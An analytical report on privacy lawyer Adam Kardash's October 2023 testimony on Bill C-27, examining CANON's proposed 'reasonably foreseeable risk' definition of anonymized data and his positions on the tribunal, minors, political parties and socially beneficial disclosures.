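# Adam Kardash's testimony to the House of Commons industry committee on Bill C-27

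## The bill, the hearing and whom Kardash represented

Adam Kardash, a Canadian privacy lawyer, testified by video on 24 October 2023 before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU), which was studying Bill C-27. The bill, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, would have replaced Canada's private-sector privacy law and added a statute on artificial intelligence, but Parliament never passed it. Kardash spoke for the Canadian Anonymization Network (CANON), a not-for-profit organization of large data holders. The bill's privacy rules would not have applied to "anonymized" information, meaning data altered so far that it no longer counts as information about an identifiable person. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2023), the official transcript, Kardash called the bill's threshold for anonymizing data "extremely high and practically unworkable",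 and his main request was that members add the idea of reasonably foreseeable risk to the definition.

### The bill and the committee's study

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), a Library of Parliament guide, describes the three statutes that the bill would have enacted. The one that mattered to Kardash was the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), which would have governed what organizations could do with personal information in commercial activity. The second would have set up a tribunal to impose penalties recommended by the Privacy Commissioner, the federal officer who oversees privacy law. These penalties could have reached $10 million or 3% of an organization's gross global revenue, whichever was higher. The third, the Artificial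 Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have required anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output. A minister could have ordered a system out of use if it posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

Bill C-27 would have repealed the privacy part of the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which dates from 2000, and kept the rest as the Electronic Documents Act. PIPEDA sets out its main duties as a list of principles in a schedule, in language that does not read like legislation. The bill's replacement, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have turned those principles into ordinary statutory provisions. Consent would have remained the default basis for using someone's data, with new exceptions. The CPPA would also have added a right to have information deleted, a right to an explanation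 of some automated decisions, and a power for the Commissioner to issue orders.

PIPEDA defines neither anonymized nor de-identified information, according to the law firm Blakes' *Privacy Reform Redux*. The definition Kardash wanted to change was therefore new law. The government's one earlier attempt at reform, Bill C-11 of November 2020, defined "de-identify" but not "anonymize". It died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021.

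When Kardash asked for a change to the bill on 24 October 2023, the committee was still hearing witnesses. The bill had been referred to it in April 2023, and the study had begun in September (Government of Canada, *Question Period Note*). Members began clause-by-clause consideration, the stage at which a committee votes on amendments, only in April 2024. The minister had already conceded that parts of the bill needed work, and Rick Perkins, a Conservative member, complained at the hearing that the minister now had to amend his own bill eight times. Some of those changes would have recognized privacy as a fundamental right in the preamble and purpose clause of the CPPA, and others would have strengthened protection for children. The minister was also proposing amendments to AIDA, on which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) had prepared a briefing sheet for 19 October.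 On 26 October, Thompson and Rees-Jones (2023) reported in *Canada's federal privacy reform* that the government had released the wording of its CPPA amendments after questions in the committee. They thought the changes largely expanded the Commissioner's powers.

### Kardash, CANON and the rest of the panel

Kardash chaired the national privacy and data management practice at the law firm Osler, Hoskin & Harcourt, and told the committee that he had worked exclusively on privacy for more than 20 years. He also led AccessPrivacy, Osler's privacy advisory service. Five weeks after Bill C-27 was introduced, he and Khaled El Emam, a data scientist who later testified beside him, gave a presentation on how the bill treated identifiable data. Within a week of that presentation, he hosted an AccessPrivacy call on the bill with Teresa Scassa of the University of Ottawa.

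When a member raised the case of the telecommunications company Telus, whose mobility data had gone to the Public Health Agency of Canada during the pandemic, Kardash said he had acted in the Privacy Commissioner's investigation of it. He did not say for whom. According to Kardash, the Commissioner's office concluded that the agency had received no identifiable data, so the consent rules did not apply.

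Telus was also one of CANON's founders. Kardash and Kosseim (2019), in *Canadian Anonymization Network launched*, announced the network in May 2019 as an informal group meant to promote anonymization as a way of using data that respects privacy. Its other co-founders were Symcor, Privacy Analytics and AccessPrivacy, so Kardash's own firm helped to create the body for which he testified. The remaining sponsors were the telecoms companies Bell and Rogers, TD Bank and the credit bureau TransUnion. *Dismantling Data De-Identification*, a critical essay on the practice, adds the payment processor Moneris and the bank CIBC to the list of members and calls CANON an industry lobby group.

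That label leaves out some of the participants. Kardash described the membership as large data custodians from the public, private and health sectors, and a senior official said, in remarks recorded on openparliament.ca, that Statistics Canada took part. The Privacy Commissioner's office has also helped pay for CANON's research. El Emam's *Practices for generating non-identifiable data* describes a project, supported by the office's grants programme, that interviewed CANON members about how they remove identifying information from data. Still, the companies that founded and sponsored the network hold very large amounts of customer data, and they stood to gain from a definition that put more of it outside the law. Their interest affects how much weight to give the support Kardash reported for his proposal, but not whether he read the definition correctly.

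Kardash reported a good deal of support. CANON set up a working group in August 2022 to review the bill, took comments from what he called stakeholders across all sectors, and held a workshop that more than 100 people attended. Later in the hearing he said that the proposed change to the definition was "universally accepted in all our discussions". He told members how many people took part but not who they were, and people who come to an anonymization network's workshop are likely to want anonymization to be feasible. The consultation is decent evidence that data holders agreed with one another, but little evidence of what consumer groups would have thought.

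Nor did anyone on the panel speak for such a group. Of the five witnesses, three were partners in law firms:

- David Fraser of McInnes Cooper, who advises mostly international businesses on Canadian privacy law, thought that PIPEDA worked "pretty well as it is".
- Éloïse Gratton, national leader of the privacy practice at Borden Ladner Gervais, wanted the CPPA closer to European and Quebec law on several points, and shared Kardash's objection to the definition of "anonymize".
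- Daniel Therrien had been Privacy Commissioner from 2014 to 2022. He argued that the bill still gave commercial interests more weight than privacy.
- El Emam, who holds a Canada research chair in medical AI at the University of Ottawa, completed CANON's opening statement with the technical case for the amendment.

Fraser, Gratton and Therrien appeared as individuals, while Kardash represented the Canadian Anonymization Network (CANON). The transcript lists him as "Partner, Canadian Anonymization Network", which combines his job at Osler with his role at the hearing. For CANON, he proposed the new definition of "anonymize" and extra safeguards on a provision that let organizations disclose de-identified data without consent for "socially beneficial purposes", and he referred members to the network's written submission for both. When Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party asked about the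 tribunal, Kardash said he was "personally" fully in favour of it. He also said that, in his personal view, the bill should have covered political parties. He did not always say whom he was speaking for. On the new exceptions to consent for business activities, he moved from "my sense" to "our careful review" within a few sentences, and on the age of a minor he gave an opinion without saying whose it was. Only the positions he tied to CANON's submission or consultations can be attributed to the network.

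Kardash makes no argument about AIDA in the transcript. Fraser and Therrien both raised the AI statute in their opening remarks, and members directed their questions about it to them. Kardash came closest to discussing it when Francesco Sorbara, a Liberal member, asked whether the legislation could cope with change in privacy and AI. Kardash said the drafting was technologically neutral, then discussed consent and accountability, which are matters of privacy law.

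Kardash knew that AIDA touched his subject. *Exploring the Concept of Identifiability in Canada's Proposed Consumer Privacy Protection Act* (El Emam and Kardash, 2022) includes a slide of his that cites section 6(a) of AIDA, which would have required anyone using anonymized data in a regulated AI activity to establish measures on how the data was anonymized. The Centre for Free Expression's *Privacy Compromised* lists a written submission from CANON on de-identification and anonymization, in a file dated 7 December 2022. At the hearing, Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois quoted a CANON paper that he dated to May 2023. Kardash described the network's proposals to the committee as revisions to "several provisions within the CPPA" and named none to AIDA. The written brief could still have mentioned AIDA in passing, and neither his description of the proposals nor his silence at the hearing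 is evidence that he supported or opposed regulating AI.

### Three states of data

Kardash's request makes sense only in light of how the CPPA classified information. In a hypothetical example, a medical supply shop keeps a record of a customer named Anne Roy.

| Field | Identifiable | De-identified | Anonymized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Anne Roy | Customer 4471 | Deleted |
| Street address | 12 Elm Street | Deleted | Deleted |
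| Postal code | E1C 4Z7 | E1C 4Z7 | New Brunswick |
| Date of birth | 3 May 1961 | 3 May 1961 | Aged 60 to 69 |
| Purchase | Walking frame, 9 June 2023 | Walking frame, 9 June 2023 | Mobility aid, 2023 |

El Emam and Kardash call the name and street address direct identifiers, as they do an email address or a social insurance number. Each identifies one person by itself. A postal code or a date of birth is an indirect identifier. Many people share it, but a few such facts together may fit only one person. Visible characteristics are also indirect identifiers, and the slides give mobility devices as an example.

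All of the CPPA applied to the record in its first state. The shop needed Roy's consent unless a statutory exception applied, and it could use her data only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It had to protect the record and report a serious breach. Roy could ask to see the data the shop held about her and, with some exceptions, have it deleted.

Removing the direct identifiers produces the second column. The bill called this de-identified information and defined it as still carrying a risk of identification. Someone who knew Roy's birthday and postal code could identify her at once. The CPPA therefore still treated the record as personal information for most purposes, but Charland and colleagues list a dozen provisions for which it did not. Without Roy's consent, the shop could de-identify the record and then use it for internal research, analysis and development.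 It could also pass the record to a hospital, a university or a government body for a socially beneficial purpose. Roy's rights of access and deletion no longer applied to the record. But the shop had to apply technical and administrative measures in proportion to the sensitivity of the data and, with limited exceptions, could not use the record to identify her again.

For the third column the shop has to deal with the indirect identifiers as well. One method is generalization, which replaces an exact value with a broader one, as with Roy's age. Another is suppression, which drops the rows that still stand out. Guidelines from Ontario's privacy regulator, which *Dismantling Data De-Identification* sets out in some detail, put a number on the result: the risk for a row is 1 divided by the number of rows that share the same identifying traits. If Roy is the only customer with her birth date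 and postal code, her risk in the second column is 1/1. If 25 customers, Roy among them, fit the broader description in the third, it falls to 1/25, or 4%. (The Ontario guidelines call this whole process "de-identification", which gives some idea of why Kardash told members that the terms cause confusion.)

Once the shop had anonymized the record, the CPPA did not apply to it, so the shop could sell it or keep it indefinitely without consent. The shop could also answer a deletion request by anonymizing the data, because the bill counted that as disposal. The ban on re-identification did not expressly cover anonymized data either. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2022) recommended extending it to such data in *CPPA problems and criticisms anonymization and pseudonymization of personal information*, partly because that would help to justify a more flexible definition.

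So a lot depended on whether the third column qualified. The bill required that no individual be identifiable from the information "by any means". Roy's row is one of 25, but a neighbour who saw her carry the walking frame out of the shop might still narrow down which row is hers, and the shop may have kept the original file.

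## The proposed change to the definition of "anonymize"

Read literally, Bill C-27 still covered the shop's file because the neighbour might find Anne Roy's row. The definition of "anonymize" determined where the CPPA's protections ended, because subsection 6(5) exempted anonymized information. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner, told the committee on 19 October 2023 that "these definitions need to be strict" for that reason. The Conservative member Ryan Williams later reminded his colleagues of this, as recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #117 for Industry, Science and Technology*. Five days after Dufresne's appearance, Kardash asked the committee to make the definition of "anonymize" less strict.

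### The words that would change

Kardash called the amendment "surgical" and said it added the concept of "reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances". He left the exact text to CANON's written submission. The table inserts his phrase into the bill's definition. A draft that a member read aloud in April 2024 has the same core wording, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

| Part of the definition | Bill C-27 | With the amendment |
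|---|---|---|
| Change to the data | "irreversibly and permanently modify" | Same |
| Method | "in accordance with generally accepted best practices" | Same |
| Required result | "no individual can be identified" | "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" that an individual can be identified |
| Routes to identification | "directly or indirectly, by any means" | Same |

CANON wanted to keep the phrase about best practices, which members later disputed. It also wanted to keep "irreversibly and permanently", which is harder to explain. According to openparliament.ca, El Emam, CANON's own expert, told the committee that good anonymization does not make data "absolutely irreversible" and that no practical standard could require it. Sookman, who wanted almost the same test, proposed a definition without "irreversibly" or "permanently". CANON's amendment would have relaxed the required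 result but kept the word "irreversibly", which a strict regulator could have relied on.

### Whether the bill required zero risk

Kardash first argued that nobody could meet the bill's test in practice. The text supports him, because the words "no individual" and "by any means" allow no exceptions. The bill's definition of "de-identify" also includes the words "though a risk of the individual being identified remains", so anonymized data presumably must carry no such risk.

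El Emam made the technical argument. He described anonymization as risk management, an approach he said was fundamental to the new international standard on de-identification. An organization first alters the data, then adds controls such as security measures and contract terms that bind whoever receives it. More sensitive data requires more controls. Together these steps can make the risk of re-identification very small, but not zero. He said the definition would therefore mostly fail in practice "when interpreted literally".

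A court might not interpret the definition literally. *C-27*, a brief by Éloïse Gratton, Nagy and Du Perron that Gratton submitted on the day of the hearing, considers whether the reference to best practices already brings in a relative standard, since experts accept a very low risk of re-identification. It still calls for Parliament to add a reasonableness standard to the definition, to avoid conflicting interpretations. Gratton told members that the bill held organizations to an absolute standard that "may be impossible to meet in practice".

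Quebec had already faced this problem with its privacy reform, now Law 25, which at first required anonymization to be irreversible, without qualification. During clause-by-clause review, the government added the words "reasonably foreseeable in the circumstances". Gratton and colleagues quote the minister, Éric Caire, as saying the law would be unrealistic without the change, and a government lawyer as saying experts found irreversibility a little "utopique" (utopian). Quebec's amendment supports Kardash better than CANON's own consultation does, because it came from a government that was tightening its privacy law.

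"Unworkable" still overstates the effect on business. A company whose dataset failed the bill's test for anonymized data would have lost the freedoms that came with that status, but it could have used the dataset for internal research as de-identified data.

Some critics of the exemption accept Kardash's premise but draw a different conclusion. York University's *Anonymous for Now* (2023) finds that current de-identification practice does not meet the CPPA's standard, and objects to lawmakers' decision to leave supposedly anonymous data unregulated. If zero risk is out of reach, Parliament could relax the definition, as Kardash asked, or keep some rules in force for anonymized data. He did not address the second option at the hearing, but El Emam's account is a reason to take it seriously. Where a file is safe partly because a contract forbids re-identification, someone has to check that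 the recipient complies, yet the CPPA's duty to safeguard data would no longer cover the file.

*Anonymization Pitfalls* (2026), a bulletin on the current rules by the law firm McMillan, says that if controls lapse and the risk of re-identification rises, the data may become personal information again and fall back under privacy law. This is only a partial safeguard because it depends on the regulator finding out.

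### The statutes and the case law

Kardash next argued that at least 12 Canadian statutes already used his contextual test or "very similar wording". He named two of them to the committee, Law 25 and Ontario's Personal Health Information Protection Act (PHIPA), which are less alike than he implied.

Under Law 25, as reproduced by the law firm Dentons, information is anonymized if it is reasonably foreseeable, "at all times", that it "irreversibly no longer allows" anyone to identify the person. PHIPA defines "de-identify", the word that the CPPA used for the weaker treatment. An Ontario hospital de-identifies a record by removing whatever identifies the patient, along with anything that someone could foreseeably use to do so, alone or with other information. Kardash was still right to compare this with the CPPA's "anonymize", because the French text of PHIPA says "anonymiser", as Gratton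 and colleagues note, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also places Ontario's threshold above the CPPA's threshold for de-identified data. According to Lerners' *De-identification, Anonymization, Aggregation*, PHIPA allows some risk of identification to remain if an assessment of the circumstances shows that it is acceptably low.

Ontario's definition depends on whether identification is reasonably foreseeable, while in Quebec the organization has to foresee that identification will stay impossible. If nobody can tell whether a database that could be used to identify the people in a file will appear in ten years, the file probably meets Ontario's definition but may not meet Quebec's. CANON's phrase is closer to Ontario's.

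Quebec also requires supervision by a qualified person and a risk assessment before anonymization, as McMillan explains. Fasken's *Data Anonymization Under Law 25* (2024) reports that the regulation imposing these duties was published in draft in December 2023 and in final form the following May, so Kardash could not have cited it in October. In evidence on openparliament.ca, another witness asked the committee to adopt Quebec's approach to the definition and to make an analysis of re-identification risk compulsory. That would have aligned the bill more fully with Quebec's law than adding only its reference to circumstances.

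Regulators outside Canada also accept some risk. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) requires the risk to be "sufficiently remote". The ICO's "motivated intruder" test, which Gratton and colleagues describe, suggests what "foreseeable" could mean. The imagined intruder is reasonably competent, searches the internet and public records, and asks people who might know something, but does not hack computers or commit burglary.

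Kardash's third argument was that Canadian courts already looked at risk in context. The main authority is *Gordon v. Canada (Health)*, a 2008 Federal Court decision. Dentons' *CPPA* explains that the case arose from an access-to-information request. The court held that information is about an identifiable individual where there is a "serious possibility" that someone could use it, alone or with other available information, to identify that person. The Privacy Commissioner's office adopted the test for private-sector data. *Expanding the scope of privacy legislation under the Consumer Privacy Protection Act*, an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, supports Kardash here and argues that Bill C-27 would have discarded years of judicial guidance.

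"Serious possibility" and "no reasonably foreseeable risk" are different tests, however. Under *Gordon*, data can carry a small, known risk and still fall outside privacy law, because the possibility is not serious. CANON's wording allows no reasonably foreseeable risk, so on its face it is stricter. Sookman takes the opposite view, treating "reasonably foreseeable" as a more practical alternative to the Commissioner's "serious possibility", and says that the weight of Canadian authority favours it. Judges might well reconcile the tests by treating a remote risk as one that nobody could reasonably foresee. Kardash's claim that his proposal was "fully consistent" with the case law depended on that reading, but he did not explain this to the committee. Past decisions also do not settle what Parliament should put in a new statute.

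His last argument was about what companies would do if the federal standard differed from the provincial ones. Sébastien Lemire of the Bloc Québécois asked what would happen to Quebec businesses that operated across the border and had to follow both laws. Kardash predicted confusion and "reticence risk", which he defined as "the risk of not doing anything". He added that people would ask why Parliament had left out the contextual test. This is a sound point about interpretation, because a lawyer who compared the federal and Quebec definitions would assume that the missing words mattered. His prediction about behaviour is weaker, since he gave no example of a project a company had dropped. A contextual test also creates some uncertainty, because a company has to judge what is foreseeable before any regulator does.

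### A file with 11 matching rows

Suppose the medical supply shop arranges its file so that every customer shares their visible traits with at least 10 others. Under Ontario's calculation, a neighbour who knows that Roy is in the file has at most a 1/11 (about 0.09) chance of picking her row.

El Emam told members that Health Canada had precisely defined a "very small" risk, but he did not give the figure. The department's guidance on the public release of clinical information uses a threshold of 0.09, which is the same 1 in 11 rounded to two decimal places.

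Suppose the shop sends the file to a hospital under a contract that forbids re-identification, and the hospital logs every use. If those controls reduce the chance of anyone trying to identify Roy to 1 in 10, the overall risk is 1/10 × 1/11, or about 0.009. If the shop posts the same rows online, the chance of an attempt rises back towards 1. This is what Kardash meant by "contextual risk", a term that the Liberal member Ryan Turnbull asked him to explain.

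Read literally, the bill's definition excludes both versions because it allows no risk of identification. A risk of 1 in 110 is too high, and so is 1 in 1,000. A neighbour who learned the purchase date from another source could also improve on the 1 in 110 odds.

The hospital's copy would probably meet CANON's definition. The online copy is less certain. It meets Health Canada's figure for public release, but the amendment contained no figure, so the shop would have to persuade the Commissioner that 0.09 was low enough. The shop could also hardly call the risk unforeseeable after calculating it. Kardash made this problem slightly worse by leaving out "reasonably" when he told Williams that anonymized data has "no foreseeable risk, in the circumstances". The amendment does what El Emam wanted only if "no reasonably foreseeable risk" means "no more than a very small risk". A definition that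 used the second phrase would have matched his testimony better.

There is one kind of harm that neither definition clearly covers. If all 11 rows record a walking frame, the neighbour learns what Roy bought without finding out which row is Roy's.

### The Telus mobility data

Williams raised the case of Telus and the Public Health Agency of Canada, asking whether the CPPA, with CANON's amendments, would "fix that situation". Kardash said the amendments made no difference to it because the agency had received no identifiable data. He also praised the Privacy Commissioner's office for its work. Kardash took part in the investigation himself, which is a good reason to read his summary alongside the published findings.

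The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the collection and use of de-identified mobility data* (2023) describes a platform on which Telus held records from 9 million devices. Each record had a scrambled device identifier, a cell tower's location and the connection times. Two employees of the agency and five from a federal research centre could view these records but not copy them. They could export only totals covering at least 20 devices, a full day and an area no smaller than a census subdivision. Telus checked each extract before release, and its terms prohibited attempts to re-identify people.

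Without those controls, the device records would have been easy to exploit. The office cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. It said that removing identifiers was not enough for such data, then considered the aggregation, the restrictions on access, the contracts and the agency's lack of motive to identify people. It applied *Gordon*, found no serious possibility of identification, and dismissed the 12 complaints as not well-founded. This is very close to the method El Emam described. The office also stated that no known method eliminates the risk of identification, which suggests that even the totals would not have counted as anonymized under a literal reading of Bill C-27.

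The findings are narrower than Kardash's answer might suggest. The office applied the Privacy Act, which governs federal institutions, and its conclusion covers only what the agency received. The office did not assess whether the companies had complied with privacy law when they collected and used the location data, so the findings do not settle whether Telus needed its customers' consent to build the platform.

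Part of the office's reasoning is also open to question. A second supplier, BlueDot, gave the agency totals drawn from phone apps and left out those based on too few devices. The office described BlueDot's minimum as above the threshold of 11 that an expert had proposed in a court case, but the minimum was five for most of the two-year contract and rose to 20 in January 2022.

McMillan reports that under the same test, the Commissioner's office found in March 2026 that the grocery chain Loblaw had not shown its data from closed loyalty accounts to be anonymous. Loblaw had deleted names and contact details but kept purchase histories and internet addresses. It had not aggregated the records, and each former member's history remained separate.

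Daniel Therrien, who had been commissioner when the complaints arrived, told Williams that he agreed "in large part" with Kardash. He agreed with the principle that truly anonymized information could be shared more freely, while de-identified information remained personal and required consent. But he said that when the matter came before him, his office had not seen the measures the companies took. In February 2022, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, he had told members of Parliament that the office offered to review the techniques but the government relied on other experts. Nobody asked him on 24 October whether he supported CANON's definition, and he did not offer a view.

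Williams's underlying complaint was that people did not know where their data was going. Citizen Lab's *Mobility Data and Canadian Privacy Law Explained* (2022) makes the same criticism of the programme, and the Commissioner's office agreed that the government had not adequately informed Canadians. The office could only recommend improvement, because the Privacy Act imposes no duty of transparency where an institution collects no personal information. CANON's amendment would have left a similar gap in the private-sector law. The stricter definition would not necessarily have required consent either, because clause 39's exception for socially beneficial purposes might have covered the disclosure.

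## His other positions, compared with other witnesses

CANON also proposed changes to clause 39. Kardash explained them when Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal member, asked whether the clause protected Canadians well enough. Kardash also gave most of his remaining positions in short answers to members' questions, and he had little time to defend them.

### Socially beneficial purposes

Clause 39's exception to consent covered disclosures of de-identified data for purposes related to health, public amenities or infrastructure, or the environment, and the government could add other purposes by regulation. Charland and colleagues explain that the recipient could be a public body such as a hospital, an organization with a legal mandate to pursue the purpose, or another entity that the government named by regulation.

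Kardash called such disclosures "data for good" but wanted more safeguards. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 091* (2023), CANON asked that the organization notify the Privacy Commissioner, sign an agreement binding the recipient, and follow any further government regulations.

Suppose the medical supply shop sends a hospital its de-identified records, which still show Anne Roy's birth date and postal code. Clause 39 as drafted would have let the shop do this without telling Roy or the Commissioner and without a contract with the hospital. The missing contract was the more serious gap. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Issue Sheets on the Study of Bill C-27* (2023), which staff prepared for Dufresne's appearance, say that the offence of re-identifying someone would probably not extend to the recipient. A hospital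 employee who used the birth date to find Roy might therefore not have committed an offence under the CPPA. Dufresne's office supported the clause but wanted agreements that prohibited re-identification, which is close to what CANON proposed.

Gaheer confused de-identified information with anonymized data when he thought that the former already met "a pretty high bar". Kardash had said in his opening statement that the standard for anonymized data was very high, but removing the direct identifiers is enough to de-identify a record. Kardash did not correct Gaheer and so missed a chance to argue for the safeguards he wanted, since the low bar for de-identified data is the best reason for them.

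Éloïse Gratton asked for similar safeguards but a much wider exception that would let companies share de-identified data with each other. Gratton and colleagues see no principled reason to favour the public sector, since private firms also have the talent and resources for socially beneficial projects. They would require contracts and a privacy impact assessment, in which an organization studies the risks before it starts. Kardash mentioned her comments on the clause without saying whether he agreed with this part.

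Therrien said that including companies was "not inconceivable" but called for care. His caution seems right because a company that receives health data for a good cause may also have commercial motives, unlike a hospital with a public mandate.

Witnesses at later meetings also discussed a wider exception. At the committee's 96th meeting, a witness proposed merging clause 39 with two other exceptions so that private firms could, under certain conditions, exchange data for socially beneficial projects, study or research. In testimony on openparliament.ca, François Joli-Coeur supported using de-identified data for such purposes and noted that other panellists wanted to include private organizations.

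Robertson, a lawyer at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, wanted to restrict the clause. Her *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* summarized amendments from the group's study of the pandemic mobility data. Under these amendments, an organization would have to tell people about a disclosure and let them opt out. The Commissioner would approve the purpose, audit the sharing and have the power to stop it. CANON's notice would have informed the Commissioner, but Kardash did not ask for the Commissioner to have the power to halt a disclosure that met the clause's terms.

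The approval step in Citizen Lab's version could slow the response to an epidemic, and if many people in one area opted out, the data would give a distorted picture of it. But telling people how their data was being used would have addressed Ryan Williams's complaint about Telus, that Canadians did not know where their data was going, which CANON's safeguards would not have done.

Organizations might also have avoided clause 39 by using clause 35, which allowed them to disclose personal information for statistics, study or research without consent and without de-identifying it first. They did have to notify the Commissioner, and to show that they needed the information and could not practicably obtain consent. PIPEDA's equivalent covers "scholarly" research, and the Commissioner's office warned that without this word, organizations could use clause 35 to give data to government and bypass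 clause 39. Rick Perkins pressed Fraser and Therrien on clause 35 at the end of the hearing. Nobody asked Kardash about it, and he did not raise it, although CANON's safeguards would have achieved less unless clause 35 was tightened.

### Business activities and accountability

Gaheer also asked about the business activities exception in clause 18, which let an organization collect or use personal information without consent for certain activities, such as providing a product a customer had requested or keeping a network secure. The exception applied only if a reasonable person would expect the use and the organization did not use the data to influence anyone's behaviour or decisions. Kardash said the government had done "an excellent job" and that the permitted uses were "not particularly controversial types of uses".

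That is fair for deliveries and network security, but other parts of the clause were contentious. Perkins had complained earlier that the provision on legitimate interests let a business use data "even if it harms the individual". The provision did permit some harm if the organization's interest outweighed it. Gratton and colleagues thought the clause was too narrow, partly because it covered collection and use but not disclosure. A shop might therefore still need consent to give a customer's address to a delivery company that did not count as its service provider.

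Kardash defended exceptions to consent on the ground that they leave an organization's other duties in place. But the Commissioner's office had pointed out that section 122(1)(a) would let the government make regulations taking an activity outside the Act completely, which would remove those duties as well.

Kardash described the whole bill to Francesco Sorbara as fundamentally "an accountability-based regime". An organization stays responsible for the data it controls, even when a contractor handles it, and has to run a privacy management program that the Commissioner can inspect. Kardash thought technology-neutral drafting would let practices change over time within this framework, and Fraser also expected the law to last.

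Therrien wanted rules general enough to still apply as technology changed, but he thought PIPEDA had too few of them. He also doubted that complaints would expose most violations, because people rarely know how companies use their data. He therefore wanted the Commissioner to be able to audit a company without first suspecting a violation, whereas the bill required reasonable grounds. Such audits would have strengthened the kind of accountability Kardash praised, because it depends on somebody checking what companies do.

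### The tribunal

The panel disagreed most about the tribunal, which would have imposed penalties and heard appeals against the Commissioner's findings and orders. It would have had three to six members, at least three of them with experience in information and privacy law.

Kardash supported the tribunal because of "the sheer quantum of the potential penalties", which he put at hundreds of millions of dollars for larger corporations. At the bill's ceiling of 3% of global revenue, a company with $10 billion in revenue could have faced a $300 million penalty. He argued that a regime with penalties this large needs procedural fairness and that the tribunal would add to it.

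Fraser shared the concern but did not insist on a tribunal. He objected to a Commissioner who would be "the privacy police, the privacy judge and the privacy executioner", and wanted an independent body to decide even whether a violation had occurred. He said the Federal Court could do this and that a new tribunal would take years to set up. As a compromise, he suggested applying the extra safeguards only above a certain level of penalty.

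Businesses can now ask the Commissioner's office what it thinks of a new business model, and Gratton feared that a tribunal might affect that dialogue. She said a tribunal would also add "a layer of risk" for companies working with flexible rules. El Emam, who appeared with Kardash for CANON, said only that extra requirements can paralyse decisions when they increase uncertainty. His answer is another reason not to treat Kardash's support for the tribunal as CANON's position.

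Therrien opposed the tribunal outright. He knew of no other jurisdiction with one like it, and said that privacy regulators elsewhere, including Quebec's, make orders and set fines themselves. In a joint investigation, the federal Commissioner would have to wait for the tribunal while the other regulators' decisions took effect, and Canadians would wait longer for a remedy. He thought the Commissioner's office could separate its investigators from its adjudicators, as many administrative tribunals do, with the courts reviewing its decisions for fairness.

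Kardash's argument justifies an independent check on large penalties, but the Federal Court could provide that. It also does not explain why the tribunal should hear appeals against ordinary compliance orders, which carry no penalty. A tribunal limited to penalties would have met his concern and avoided some of the delay that worried Therrien. Dufresne's office proposed a smaller change, sending reviews of the tribunal's decisions straight to the Federal Court of Appeal to remove one stage. Bill C-36 would instead move enforcement to a new commission, according to Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm*.

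### Minors

Brad Vis, a Conservative member, asked whether the bill should define a child. Kardash didn't think so. The bill already classed minors' information as sensitive. He said this meant that an organization would need stronger safeguards for the information, and that its sensitivity would count in deciding whether a reasonable person would consider the organization's purposes appropriate. He added that children under 13 would not have the capacity to consent.

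Fraser wanted the law to set a national age of 18 and to presume that parents decide for children under 13. Without a definition, the age would depend on provincial law, which makes it hard for a company to run one program across Canada. He told members that the age of majority was 18 in Alberta and Quebec and 19 everywhere else. This was wrong, since the Commissioner's office lists six provinces where it is 18, including Ontario, but the age does vary by province.

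Under the CPPA, a company that had already scheduled someone's data for disposal could have refused to delete it immediately, unless the person was a minor. An 18-year-old in New Brunswick, where the age of majority is 19, could therefore have insisted on deletion when an 18-year-old in Ontario could not. Kardash's answer shows that the bill would have protected children without a definition, but it doesn't establish which customers a company would have had to treat as children.

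Dufresne's office suggested a definition that referred to each province's age of majority, which would have made the law clearer but not uniform across provinces. Gratton pointed out that a fixed age doesn't solve every problem either. Quebec set its age of consent at 14, which created operational problems for organizations trying to protect children.

Therrien was more concerned with what the law would require once a company knew it was dealing with a child. He wanted clause 12, which governed appropriate purposes, to refer to "the best interest of the child", a concept from the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child. He thought the minister's proposed reference to the "special interests" of minors might be too limited. Therrien's amendment is compatible with Kardash's view on definitions, but it would have given a child's interests more explicit weight than the word "sensitive"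 does.

### Political parties

Kardash wanted Parliament to go further than the government had and bring political parties under privacy law. He told Brian Masse that there was "no public policy rationale" for leaving out their use of personal information. He said the parties' existing obligations and the CPPA's protections were "not even in the same universe", because a party had little to do beyond posting a privacy statement.

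The gap exists because federal privacy law applies mainly to commercial activity. In 2019 the Commissioner's office received a complaint about the three major federal parties and concluded that PIPEDA did not cover the activities at issue, such as targeted advertising to voters, because they were not commercial. The CPPA kept this limit.

Joël Lightbound, the committee's chair, asked which duties Parliament should impose first. Kardash listed a right to complain to the Commissioner, notice of security breaches, and a right for people to see the information that political parties hold about them. Therrien chose rules on use, disclosure and security, and cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company used personal data to try to influence voters. He also said that information held by parties is almost always sensitive because it concerns political opinions. British Columbia, Quebec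 and European countries already applied privacy law to parties.

Kardash and Therrien differed slightly on how to address the exemption. Therrien suggested adding a provision to the CPPA, while Kardash thought a separate statute might be appropriate. Nobody at the meeting defended the exemption, even though it benefited the parties of all the members who would have to vote on any change.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

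Kardash left AIDA to the other witnesses, who had no final text to discuss. In a letter of 28 November, the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023) recalled that on 17 October the committee had been willing to wait until its AIDA hearings for the wording of his amendments to the act.

Fraser wanted AIDA removed from Bill C-27 and studied separately. He called the exclusion of government from the statute dangerous, since "the government has guns" and makes decisions about benefits and immigration. He also expected a constitutional challenge. When Perkins asked him to explain, Fraser said that under the division of powers, Parliament has little authority over a computer scientist at the University of Toronto or a small Nova Scotia company that adopts an AI system. He also proposed that the statute recognize companies' compliance with comparable foreign rules and exclude research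 and development, which he said posed no real risk to individuals before a product reached the public.

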